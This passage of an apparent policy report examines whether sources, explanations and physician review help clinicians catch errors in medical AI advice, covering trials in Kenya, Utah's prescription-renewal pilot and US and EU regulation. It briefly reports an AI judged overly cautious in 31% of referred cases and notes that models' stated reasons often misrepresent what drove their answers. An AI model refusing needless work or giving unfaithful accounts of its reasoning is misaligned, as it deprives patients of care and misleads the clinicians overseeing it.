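| Situation | No citation seemed to support CORA | At least one citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor wrong, CORA right: doctor adopted its answer | 17 of 50 (34%) | 93 of 121 (77%) |
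| Doctor right, CORA wrong: doctor kept own answer | 23 of 25 (92%) | 8 of 23 (35%) |

Trusting a supportive citation was reasonable on average. On the 192 questions that three doctors rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them found at least one citation supportive, and 66% when they didn't. But when CORA was wrong, clinicians resisted its answer much less if a citation seemed to support it.

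The study required the doctors to judge every passage, and the system highlighted the sentences on the topic, so the problem wasn't simply that they hadn't opened the links. A passage can mention the right disease and the right drug without showing that the drug is right for the patient.

These results don't prove that the citations changed the doctors' minds. The doctors rated the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing may have judged its sources more generously. The figures on resistance also come from only 48 decisions. Because every doctor saw citations, the study can't show what effect the same advice would have had without them. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle much of this by pairing right and wrong answers with supportive, merely relevant, contradictory or missing sources.

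They also cite a study in which citations increased people's stated trust in a model's answers even when the citations were random. Together with the results from Kim and Vaughan's team, this suggests that sources help mainly when they are accurate and the reader checks them against the claim. A reader who only notices that links are present may trust the answer more than they should.

### A link from each sentence to its source

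A more precise link could reduce the time it takes to find the right passage in a long document. *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested this with AI summaries of invented patient records. When a reader clicks a sentence in the summary, the original note opens beside it, scrolls to the matching sentence and highlights it.

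The 46 participants, who included medical students, residents and senior doctors, rated the interface an average of 86 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. Many said the links made the summary easier to trust and saved them from searching through notes. The sessions took place between November 2023 and January 2024. Two of the three authors list a company, Abstractive Health, as their affiliation.

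The study didn't measure whether participants caught more errors, and it didn't compare the system with an ordinary citation system. Its only evidence on speed is what participants reported. A trial could test both error detection and speed by planting errors in the answers and giving some clinicians sentence-level links and others links to whole documents.

Another weakness is how the system finds the source sentence. It scores each sentence in the note for similarity and picks the closest match. If the score is at least 0.70, the system labels the sentence "verified". But two sentences can be similar without one supporting the other. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" and "The patient is not allergic to penicillin" use nearly the same words but have opposite meanings. The researchers chose the threshold through clinical review and didn't formally validate it.

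A link also can't lead to something the summary leaves out, such as the week of pregnancy.

*PaperTrail* (2026) tested a related design that links each claim in an AI answer to evidence in research papers. People using it for scholarly questions reported less trust in the model than people using an ordinary interface, but the change in how much they relied on its answers wasn't statistically significant. The participants weren't reviewing medical advice, so clinicians might behave differently. The result is still a reason to be careful with studies that measure only stated trust, since people may say they trust a model less but rely on it about as much as before.

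### Why explanations may not help

An older study gave little support to the idea that a good explanation helps doctors find the flaw in a bad AI recommendation. Jabbour and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2023) gave clinicians written cases with systematically biased AI recommendations. The bias lowered diagnostic accuracy, and visual explanations of the AI's output didn't eliminate the harm, according to *AI Consilium* (2026). *AI Consilium* also describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made doctors more likely to agree with its diagnoses, although the explanations contained a fair number of errors.

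The experiment by Kim, Vaughan and colleagues shows the effect more clearly because it included both right and wrong answers. Adding an explanation to a bare answer raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong ones by almost five. For right answers without sources, adding an explanation also reduced the share of people who said they would probably ask a follow-up question from 71% to 28%.

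Explanations that contradicted themselves did help people reject wrong answers. One wrong answer was that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but the explanation included population figures of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, or about half. People still agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contained a contradiction like this, compared with 83% when it didn't. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers had a contradiction. In medicine, noticing one may also take specialist knowledge.

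A newer study of doctors seems more encouraging. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists diagnose 20 cases each from scans and short descriptions. Some worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4, which was either a diagnosis with little explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

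Radiologists given step-by-step AI explanations were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI (margin of error 5.3 to 19.2). The gains from the brief answer (5 points) and the list (2.5 points) could have been due to chance. The researchers conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors judge whether the AI's advice is right.

But the step-by-step advice was also more accurate. Its diagnosis was right in 80% of cases, compared with 75% for the brief answer and 65% for the first diagnosis on the list. An analysis that adjusted for this difference still favoured the step-by-step format. However, the researchers found no significant advantage for it when they compared only cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong. That comparison leaves out the cases where the formats differed most, so it could have missed a real benefit.

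The results on wrong advice are less encouraging. When both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists agreed with the model about 30% of the time with either the step-by-step format or the brief answer. They agreed 80% of the time with the list, perhaps because five named options make it harder to think of a sixth. Each format produced its own errors, so these figures come from different sets of cases, but they don't suggest that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists reject a wrong diagnosis more often than a brief answer did.

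The radiologists also don't seem to have judged the diagnosis by the quality of its explanation. Spitzer and colleagues report that when the step-by-step diagnosis was right, agreement was 91% if the explanation was correct and 94% if it contained an error. Many of the radiologists may have reached the right diagnosis themselves, in which case a flaw in the explanation wouldn't matter to them.

More interactive explanations can have a similar problem. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (Zhu, Sui and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that predicts patients' risks and lets clinicians explore the data behind each prediction. The 16 participants, who worked in kidney medicine and obstetrics, found the task less tiring and felt more confident in their decisions, but their accuracy was about the same. Senior clinicians used the interactive features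 more, often to challenge the system's logic, and took slightly longer. Junior clinicians, who probably had more need to check, used the system mainly to organise their analysis.

Even careful reading won't reveal an influence that the explanation leaves out, though software that monitors the reasoning trace can catch some of these.

### Holding back advice until a physician approves it

Developers can also stop a system from giving a patient individual advice until a doctor has approved the advice. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested one such system, Google's guardrailed AMIE (g-AMIE), with actors playing patients.

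The system takes the patient's medical history by chat, forms a list of possible diagnoses, and asks further questions to narrow it. A second AI agent checks every reply and removes any diagnosis or recommendation specific to the patient. At the end, g-AMIE summarises the conversation and lets the patient correct the summary. It then writes a clinical note with the patient's account, the measurable findings, an assessment and a plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

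A primary care physician later reviews the case on a screen that shows the note beside the full conversation. The physician can edit the note and the draft message, then either send the message or arrange a follow-up consultation. This would suit the woman who is 39 weeks pregnant and has leftover nitrofurantoin. The system could ask how far along she is but couldn't tell her to take the drug. But she would have to wait for a reply, and a patient with urgent symptoms might need help before the physician reviews the case.

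The researchers compared g-AMIE across 60 scenarios with a group of nurse practitioners and physician assistants and a group of physicians with less than five years of independent practice. Both groups had to take histories by text, give no individual advice, and write notes for more experienced physicians to review. g-AMIE took better histories and proposed better diagnoses and plans than either group, and the reviewing physicians made better decisions on its cases. Reviewing those cases took them less time than full consultations had in earlier research.

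The comparison disadvantaged the clinicians, who don't normally work under these rules. The nurse practitioners and physician assistants did better than the physicians on many measures, possibly because they had more experience and were more used to this kind of intake. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates what clinicians can do and doesn't reproduce ordinary practice.

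The physicians started with better drafts, so their better decisions after review don't show that they were good at catching errors. The approval step gives the doctor a finished text that they can send unchanged, as did the simulation in which most doctors missed dangerous errors in AI-written messages to patients. The g-AMIE screen has the advantage of showing the whole conversation, so a physician can check the note against what the patient said.

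That doesn't help with a question the system never asked, and the note can omit something important. In one example from the study, the note didn't mention that the patient might need hospital care. Researchers could measure how often physicians catch such omissions by removing essential steps from some of the notes and counting how many the physicians put back.

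## What is known from everyday use?

AI tools have reduced clinicians' errors in ordinary care, but there is little evidence that patients do better as a result. In Kenya, a model that checked clinicians' work during real visits cut diagnostic errors by 16%. A later randomised trial of the same tool found no significant difference in patient outcomes. Even less is known about AI that acts without a clinician's prior approval. In Utah's pilot of automated prescription renewals, physicians were still approving every renewal in August 2026.

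### What written cases leave out

The doctors in the Pakistani trial of flawed advice had 75 minutes for six written cases, or about 12 minutes each. A whole visit at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi, also takes about 12 minutes, and in that time the clinician has to question and examine the patient as well.

Small trials also miss rare errors. If a tool caused one serious error in every 10,000 visits, the 606 written plans in the NOHARM trial would probably not include one, but Penda, which has about 400,000 visits a year, would have one about every nine days. A trial that lasts an afternoon also can't show how clinicians change after months with a tool, and written cases can't show whether patients recover or get worse.

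### A model that checks the clinician

Most of Penda's patients see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a one-year internship. With the clinics' tool, AI Consult, the officer makes the decisions and the model reviews them, which reverses the usual arrangement. Each time the officer completes a key part of the electronic record, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, the software sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, which returns a green, yellow or red signal. Green means no concern, and yellow is a warning the officer can choose to open. Red is a pop-up the officer must acknowledge, but the officer can keep the original decision. One officer told a reporter that the tool helped her catch an infant's heart defect she would otherwise have missed (Michigan Public, 2026).

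*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics between January and April 2025. Penda gave the tool, AI Consult, to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each clinic. A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool. The table shows how much lower the error rate was in the group with AI Consult.

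| Type of error | First month | After active roll-out |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 17% | 32% |
| Choice of tests | 14% | 10% |
| Diagnosis | 6% (could be chance) | 16% |
| Treatment | 4% (could be chance) | 13% |

In the later period, the tool prevented about five or six diagnostic errors and seven treatment errors per 100 visits, but many errors remained. The published figures imply that the physicians found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it.

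At first, officers often ignored the alerts. They left at least one red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits, about the same as in the comparison group, where the software ran but showed officers nothing. Penda then appointed a champion in each clinic, coached officers individually, and showed them how their response to alerts compared with their colleagues'. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, while the comparison group stayed at 40%. Coaching may not explain the whole drop, because engineers had also made the tool faster and adjusted its alerts during the first month.

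The physicians judged only the notes, and officers with the tool wrote longer ones. Fuller notes can make the same care look better, which may explain part of the large improvement in history-taking. Fuller notes are less likely to explain the fall in inappropriate medicines. The physicians also often disagreed about what counted as an error. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis. The extra checking took time, as the median visit lasted 16 minutes with the tool and 13 without it.

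Even when the tool's last signal on treatment was green, the physicians found a treatment error in 34% of visits, compared with 68% when it was red. For the choice of tests, the error rate was about 30% whatever the colour.

### Did the patients do better?

In the first study, 3.8% of patients in the AI group and 4.3% in the other group said in a follow-up call eight days later that they weren't feeling better. The difference could be due to chance, and fewer than 40% of patients answered the call.

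*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a randomised trial that ran from April to July 2025. The trial included 103 clinical officers and more than 9,000 patients, and followed almost all of the patients. Its main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient returned with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care elsewhere, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis.

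Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a margin of error from 45% lower to 8% higher. The result probably changed direction because the two groups drew patients from the clinics in different proportions. One clinic supplied 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other.

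The trial therefore makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a small one. It was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%. The trial may also have understated the tool's effect. It started four days after the first study ended, so some officers in the comparison group may already have learned from the tool, and it added no incentives to act on the alerts.

Experts rated the AI group's recorded diagnoses and treatment plans as better, but its use of antibiotics for fever and its treatment of high blood pressure were not clearly better. The AI group's antibiotics cost an average of 15 cents less, and the model cost four cents per patient to run.

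The experts also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. They rated 92% of the model's responses as safe and appropriate, and 4% as at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57%, and not at all in 23%. The experts thought the officer's choice was unjustified in 72% of cases. Officers evidently relied too little on the model, as did doctors in the NOHARM trial, who left much of a model's good advice unused. These results provide little evidence about whether clinicians can catch a model's mistakes, because the model at Penda was used to find clinicians' mistakes.

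### Prescription renewals in Utah

Utah is testing a chatbot from the company Doctronic that is meant to renew prescriptions without a clinician's prior approval. It has handled renewal requests for about 190 drugs since January 2026. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the chatbot to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. The chatbot can't start or change a treatment, or renew controlled drugs.

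The chatbot confirms the patient's identity, looks up the prescription in a pharmacy database, and asks about the patient's medical history. It is designed to send a straightforward renewal to the pharmacy and pass anything else to a doctor.

Utah's pilot of Doctronic's AI prescription renewals has three phases. In the first, a licensed practitioner must approve every renewal. In the second, the company will check 10% of cases, and in the third it will check cases at random, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. Accounts differ on when full review can end. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* says it can end after the first 250 patients, with physicians reviewing the next 1,000 afterwards. Medical Economics (2026) says it can end after 250 renewals in each drug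 class, which would mean 5,000 reviews if there were 20 classes.

Even 250 renewals without a serious error would be weak evidence of safety. As a rule of thumb, if an event doesn't occur in *n* cases, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 250 cases, that is 1.2%, or about one in 80.

Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. A second physician reviewed the renewals that the first didn't approve, and at least one of the two found 97% of the recommended renewals appropriate. At these rates, the AI would recommend 720 renewals out of 1,000 requests. The first physician would disagree with about 65 of them, and both physicians would disagree with about 22.

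The 97% agreement rate was measured in a way that favors the AI. The second physician apparently saw only the cases that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the rate but not lower it. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, and they were checking work the AI had already done, which could encourage automation bias. The state has started an independent review.

When the AI didn't recommend renewal and passed the case on for clinical reasons, physicians considered 31% of those decisions overly cautious. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more. That would raise coverage, but it could let through some renewals that a doctor would have stopped.

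About three months into the pilot, the state office had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and it didn't yet have robust evidence of benefits. The lack of reports is reassuring about the system when a doctor approves each renewal, but it doesn't show how safe the system would be without that approval.

Utah's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April. The board had learned of the 6 January agreement only after it took effect, according to its letter (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), the board's chair, Alan Smith, expressed concern that the pilot's drug list includes blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient has developed a stomach ulcer since the last prescription. Eric Bressman, a professor of medicine, told the newspaper that Utah should have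 demanded data on renewals before the launch. The only publication on Doctronic's technology at the time was a company paper on diagnosis rather than renewals.

Smith's objection is about missing patient facts, as in the nitrofurantoin example, where the week of pregnancy was unstated. The chatbot can ask about new illnesses, but a patient may not know about an ulcer or think to mention it. A doctor who renews a prescription without seeing the patient could miss it too, so the best comparison would be with ordinary renewals. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) makes a similar comparison in considering whether the AI should need access to the patient's health record.

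The state has since removed several drugs from the list, including one for irregular heartbeats, and set up a working group with the board. In October 2026, it approved three more pilots, covering first prescriptions for acne, further prescription refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the acne pilot has three stages of physician review. All three pilots could eventually operate without human review, according to *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026).

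### Patients on their own

When someone at home asks a general chatbot about symptoms, there may be no clinician to check the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, studied this kind of use with 1,298 people in the UK. Each person read up to two of ten invented medical scenarios, named the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+, or whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

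The models did very well when the researchers gave them the full scenario, but much of that performance was lost when people used them.

| Stage | At least one relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model given the full scenario | 91% to 99%, depending on the model |
| Model in conversation with a participant | 66% to 73% |
| Participant's final answer | Less than 34.5% |

The first loss occurred partly because people left out important details. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, people began by giving only part of the necessary information. The second loss occurred because people often didn't include the model's correct suggestions in their answers. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, of which only a third were correct, and participants were barely better than chance at picking the right ones.

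People without an assigned chatbot had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people who had one, though the figures suggest they still succeeded less than half the time. The groups were about equally good at choosing what to do, and roughly 43% of answers were correct overall.

Small differences in wording could have serious effects. Two people sent the model very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. One reply advised seeking emergency care, and the other advised lying down in a dark room.

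These results may not apply to current chatbots, because all three models are now old. The participants also weren't ill. Real patients can describe what they feel and have more reason to ask follow-up questions, but they may also be frightened or confused. A newer model might do better by asking for missing details, but high exam scores wouldn't show that it does. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about the relevant conditions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. Tests in which another model played the patient also gave better results than tests with people.

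### Does long use weaken the skills that review depends on?

A clinician who relies on AI for years may become worse at noticing when it is wrong. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared how doctors performed without the software before and after they began using it regularly.

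The share of these examinations that found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. HMP Global Learning Network reports a margin of error of 1.6 to 10.5 points for the six-point drop. The doctors worked at four Polish centres and had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, according to The Hospitalist, so inexperience doesn't explain the fall.

But the study was observational, and other changes at the time may explain the result. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told Science Media Centre Spain (2025) that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. The heavier workload may have led doctors to find fewer growths.

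The finding applies only loosely to question answering. Colonoscopy requires constant visual attention, and a doctor who expects the software to highlight growths may search less carefully. Checking a written answer depends more on medical knowledge and on noticing what is missing. Those skills could also fade if doctors stop working through problems themselves, but the colonoscopy study didn't test them. The study also measured how doctors work without AI, while a reviewer has the AI's answer on the screen.

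The first Penda study suggests the opposite. Among officers who could see the alerts, the share of visits in which the tool's first check produced a red alert fell from 45% at the start of the study to 35% at the end. In the comparison group, it stayed between 45% and 50%. The officers who saw the alerts seem to have learned to avoid some mistakes before the tool flagged them, perhaps because they had to make their own decision first. They may also have learned to write notes that didn't trigger alerts. The study lasted less than three months and didn't test the officers with the tool switched off.

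Neither study measured whether clinicians became worse at catching a model's errors. A hospital could test this by occasionally planting errors in AI answers during training sessions and comparing clinicians' results over several years.

### Incident reports

Penda's staff can report any event that harmed or could have harmed a patient. During the first study, they filed 12 reports, seven in the AI group and five in the other. Reviewers found no case in which the tool's advice caused harm, but they found harm that it failed to prevent.

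One patient died in each group, and the tool had produced red alerts for both. The patient in the comparison group was a young adult with chest pain, whose officer couldn't see the alerts. In the AI group, an infant with low oxygen levels died. Red alerts weren't reliably visible at that stage of the roll-out, and it is unclear whether the infant's officer saw them. In three other cases in the AI group, the tool missed the problem. In one, it failed to suggest an alternative to a drug that the patient should not have taken in the first trimester of pregnancy.

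The later trial recorded 33 serious adverse events, including six deaths, and independent reviewers linked none of them to the tool. Even if the reviewers were right about every case, the 3/*n* rule means that the tool could still cause serious harm to about one patient in 1,560, or roughly 250 patients a year at Penda's volume. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events, and they decided not to extend theirs.

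Incident reports also depend on someone noticing the error and connecting it to the AI. This is harder when the error is an omission. A patient who follows bad advice from a chatbot at home may have nobody to report it to.

Evidence on patient outcomes is scarce too. The Penda trial was one of the first randomised trials to test whether generative AI improves outcomes, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*.

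## What do regulators require of sources and human review?

US law exempts some medical software from regulation as a device if it is meant to let a health professional check the basis for its recommendations. EU law will require developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them. For medical devices, however, this duty starts in August 2028, and a pending reform could remove most of it. Neither law requires a developer to show how many errors human reviewers catch.

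### The US exemption

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its developer intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016, Congress made an exception for some software that supports clinical decisions, in a law called the 21st Century Cures Act. The criteria appear in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a consultancy's transcript of the FDA's current interpretation of the law. They concern what the developer intends the software to do, and a function must meet all four:

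1. It does not acquire or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from monitors such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as patient records, clinical studies or guidelines.
3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for those recommendations independently, so that the professional doesn't rely primarily on them when deciding about a patient.

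A function that fails any of these criteria is a device. Software that raises an alarm for stroke or sepsis fails because the clinician has no time to review its basis. Software that advises patients fails because its user isn't a health professional, though the FDA chooses not to enforce device rules against some low-risk products.

The FDA's current guidance on clinical decision support software dates from 29 January 2026. It made a minor correction to the 6 January version, which had replaced the 2022 guidance. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) lists it as final, but it is not binding, and developers may meet the law's criteria in other ways. The law firm Cooley calls the January changes incremental in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026).

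In a change that matters for chatbots, the FDA is now more relaxed about software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options, according to Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update*. The agency won't enforce device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria. One of the FDA's examples is software that recommends a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotics.

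That is close to the nitrofurantoin case. Whether only one drug is appropriate for a pregnant patient may depend on the week of pregnancy, her allergies and the urine culture, so the developer of a chatbot that answers any medical question can't confirm in advance that every single-drug answer meets the FDA's condition.

### What developers should show

The FDA recommends that developers give clinicians several kinds of information, in the software or its labelling. The right-hand column applies each recommendation to the antibiotic question.

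| Subject | What the FDA recommends showing | Antibiotic example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The intended users and patients | Prescribers treating urinary infections, including in pregnancy |
| Inputs | The information the software needs, how to obtain it and why it matters | Week of pregnancy, allergies, culture result |
| Sources | Identified sources that the user can obtain and understand, such as guidelines with a date or version | The NICE entry and its date |
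| Logic | The general method in plain language | A language model searches guidelines and writes an answer |
| Data and limits | The data behind the method, the results of validation studies, and patient groups with untested or variable performance | Error rates for pregnant patients |
| The individual patient | Relevant facts, how the software applied its logic to them, and any missing or unexpected data | A notice that the week of pregnancy is missing |

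The notice in the last row would address the central problem in the nitrofurantoin case. The FDA also advises developers to put the most relevant information first to avoid overloading users. OpenEvidence's long reference lists may conflict with that advice.

In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples of software that fails the fourth criterion, a tool ranks treatments for depression using clinical studies. It counts as a device because it doesn't provide the full study reports, identify the studies that best match the patient, or show the warnings on the drug labels. A tool that left out the warning about nitrofurantoin at term would have a similar defect.

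The other tool suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It doesn't adequately disclose which patient information it uses, and it gives too little detail about its training and validation data for a doctor to judge whether the results apply to their patients. It also doesn't show the key variables that influenced its recommendations.

### What counts as the basis?

Older decision software matches a patient's details to the criteria in a guideline, so the guideline both justifies the recommendation and explains how the program produced it. With a language model, the justification and the cause can differ. For example, NICE guidance may support a drug that the model recommended because of a colleague's remark.

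Most of the FDA's recommendations concern the justification for an answer. A developer can name the sources, describe the general method and report test results without knowing what produced a particular answer. But the FDA also wants clinicians to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient, and it criticizes the mammogram tool for not showing which variables influenced its output.

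A language model can write a list of influential variables for any answer, but the list may be wrong because a model's stated reasons are often a poor guide to what influenced its answer. A developer could therefore appear to meet the recommendation with an inaccurate list, and the FDA doesn't ask developers to test the list's accuracy.

Reading "basis" as the medical justification is more workable and fits the law's purpose, which is to let professionals rely on their own judgement. A doctor who reads the NICE entry and knows the week of pregnancy can make a sound decision without knowing what influenced the model. On this reading, a product can be exempt even if its stated reasoning is unfaithful, provided that doctors consult the sources. But the law requires only that the developer intends to enable a review, so a product could qualify even if few users ever open a link.

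### The case for the exemption and the case against

Doctors consult textbooks and colleagues without a device regulator's approval, and a tool that finds and summarises guidelines serves some of the same purpose. Reviewing every such tool before release could deprive patients of their benefits. The Kenyan studies give this argument some support, because clinicians there made fewer errors when a model checked their work.

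Congress also meant to let developers build some tools outside the FDA's jurisdiction. Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* reports that Senator Bill Cassidy thought the 2022 guidance departed unacceptably from the Cures Act. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) warns that a poorly designed framework could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment. The Chamber's members include device makers and AI developers, which would benefit from lighter rules.

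The main argument against the exemption is that it depends on doctors checking the sources, which they often don't do. Doctors say they often open the links only when an answer surprises them. The FDA assumes in its examples of exempt software that users have enough time and training to understand the sources, but many of the questions clinicians ask OpenEvidence are outside their own field.

The FDA takes automation bias into account, particularly when a decision is urgent or the software is highly automated. But excluding urgent decisions removes only part of the problem. In the Pakistani trial, flawed advice seems to have misled even doctors who had AI training and were not handling an emergency.

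An exempt function also doesn't need FDA review before release, so its developer may never have to show an outside body how often the function is wrong. A stronger rule could require developers to plant errors in some answers and measure how many the intended users catch using the sources provided. The FDA already says that some developers may need to test usability to show that their function meets the fourth criterion.

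The FDA is considering more demanding tests, but only for regulated devices. In August 2026, it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper that is neither guidance nor a proposed change in policy. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) explains that the paper would rank each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Telling a patient with chest pain whether to go to hospital would rank high, even though the software only gives information. Adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't make the advice less directive.

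The proposed tests would treat false confidence as a safety failure, count needless refusals against a product, and examine automation bias. They would not apply to software that meets all four criteria, because such software isn't a device.

The FDA also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product's release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, notes that the agency has suggested this trade for other devices but has been reluctant to make it. The FDA's paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

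### Human oversight in the EU

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act takes a different approach, making human oversight a duty instead of grounds for an exemption. Providers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives recommendations for a human decision
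- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- stop the system safely

The provider can build oversight measures into the product or specify measures for the hospital to carry out. Under Article 26, the hospital must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The Act usefully mentions automation bias explicitly, but a warning in a manual or a training course might satisfy a duty to make people aware of it, and awareness doesn't prevent over-reliance. The duty to enable correct interpretation also has a technical limit, because it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. As in the US, a clinician may have to judge the output against outside evidence.

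Article 14 applies to software that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device needs an independent conformity assessment. EU device law normally requires this assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment, and it has no equivalent of the US exemption for recommendations a professional can review. A general chatbot that its provider doesn't intend for medical use may fall outside these rules, even if doctors use it.

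The duty was to apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed this to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms that the new date covers the part of the Act that includes Article 14. Products already on the market by then need not meet the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. Older systems could therefore lack the required oversight features for years, though frequent updates to language models may bring some under the rules sooner.

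Medical devices may never come fully under these rules. The Omnibus removed machinery from most of the Act's high-risk requirements and left its safety to the law on machinery. TÜV-Verband, the German association of testing bodies, warns in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that a reform of EU device law could similarly remove medical devices. Its members have an interest in keeping testing requirements. The European Parliament's public health committee has largely kept the European Commission's version of the reform, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*.

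Since 2 August 2026, providers of new chatbots in the EU have had to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI system.

### WHO guidance and state laws

In its 2024 guidance on large multi-modal models, which can process images and other data as well as text, the World Health Organization warns that professionals may overlook errors they would otherwise have caught. It recommends that governments assign an agency to assess and approve these models for use in health care, and that they require independent audits after large-scale release. The guidance isn't binding, but it would give outside testing a larger role than the US exemption does.

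Some US states have added rules on review and disclosure. Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required clinics and doctors' offices to label messages written by generative AI about a patient's clinical information. The message must also explain how to reach a human. No label is needed if a licensed or certified health professional has read and reviewed the message.

Doctors missed most of the errors in the simulation with AI-written replies to patients, which weakens the case for dropping the warning after review. Under this California exception, patients could have received those faulty messages without any sign that AI had written them. A label wouldn't correct the errors, but it might prompt some patients to ask a question.

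A 2025 Texas law, SB 1188, requires practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations to review the records the AI creates and to tell patients that they use AI. Practitioners must therefore disclose their use of AI even when they have reviewed its output.

### Who is liable for a wrong answer?

In the United States, a patient injured by a doctor's decision can sue the doctor for malpractice, whether or not the doctor used AI. The court asks whether a reasonably careful doctor would have acted the same way. A doctor who prescribed nitrofurantoin at 39 weeks of pregnancy would find that hard to defend, because the drug's label rules it out and the NICE link in the answer led to a warning.

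Courts have decided few cases involving AI advice. According to Medical Economics, a speaker on an American Medical Association panel said the prevailing view is that physicians who use AI are ultimately responsible. The association itself holds that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to manage the risk.

The patient may also be able to sue the developer, because exemption from device law doesn't protect a developer from lawsuits. If anything, exempt software has less protection than some regulated devices, because a 2008 Supreme Court decision, *Riegel v. Medtronic*, blocks many state-law claims over devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review. But the developer can try to shift the blame by arguing that the doctor made the decision and had the means to check the answer. The software was exempted from device regulation on the same assumption that the doctor could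 check it.

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A human operator can absorb the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

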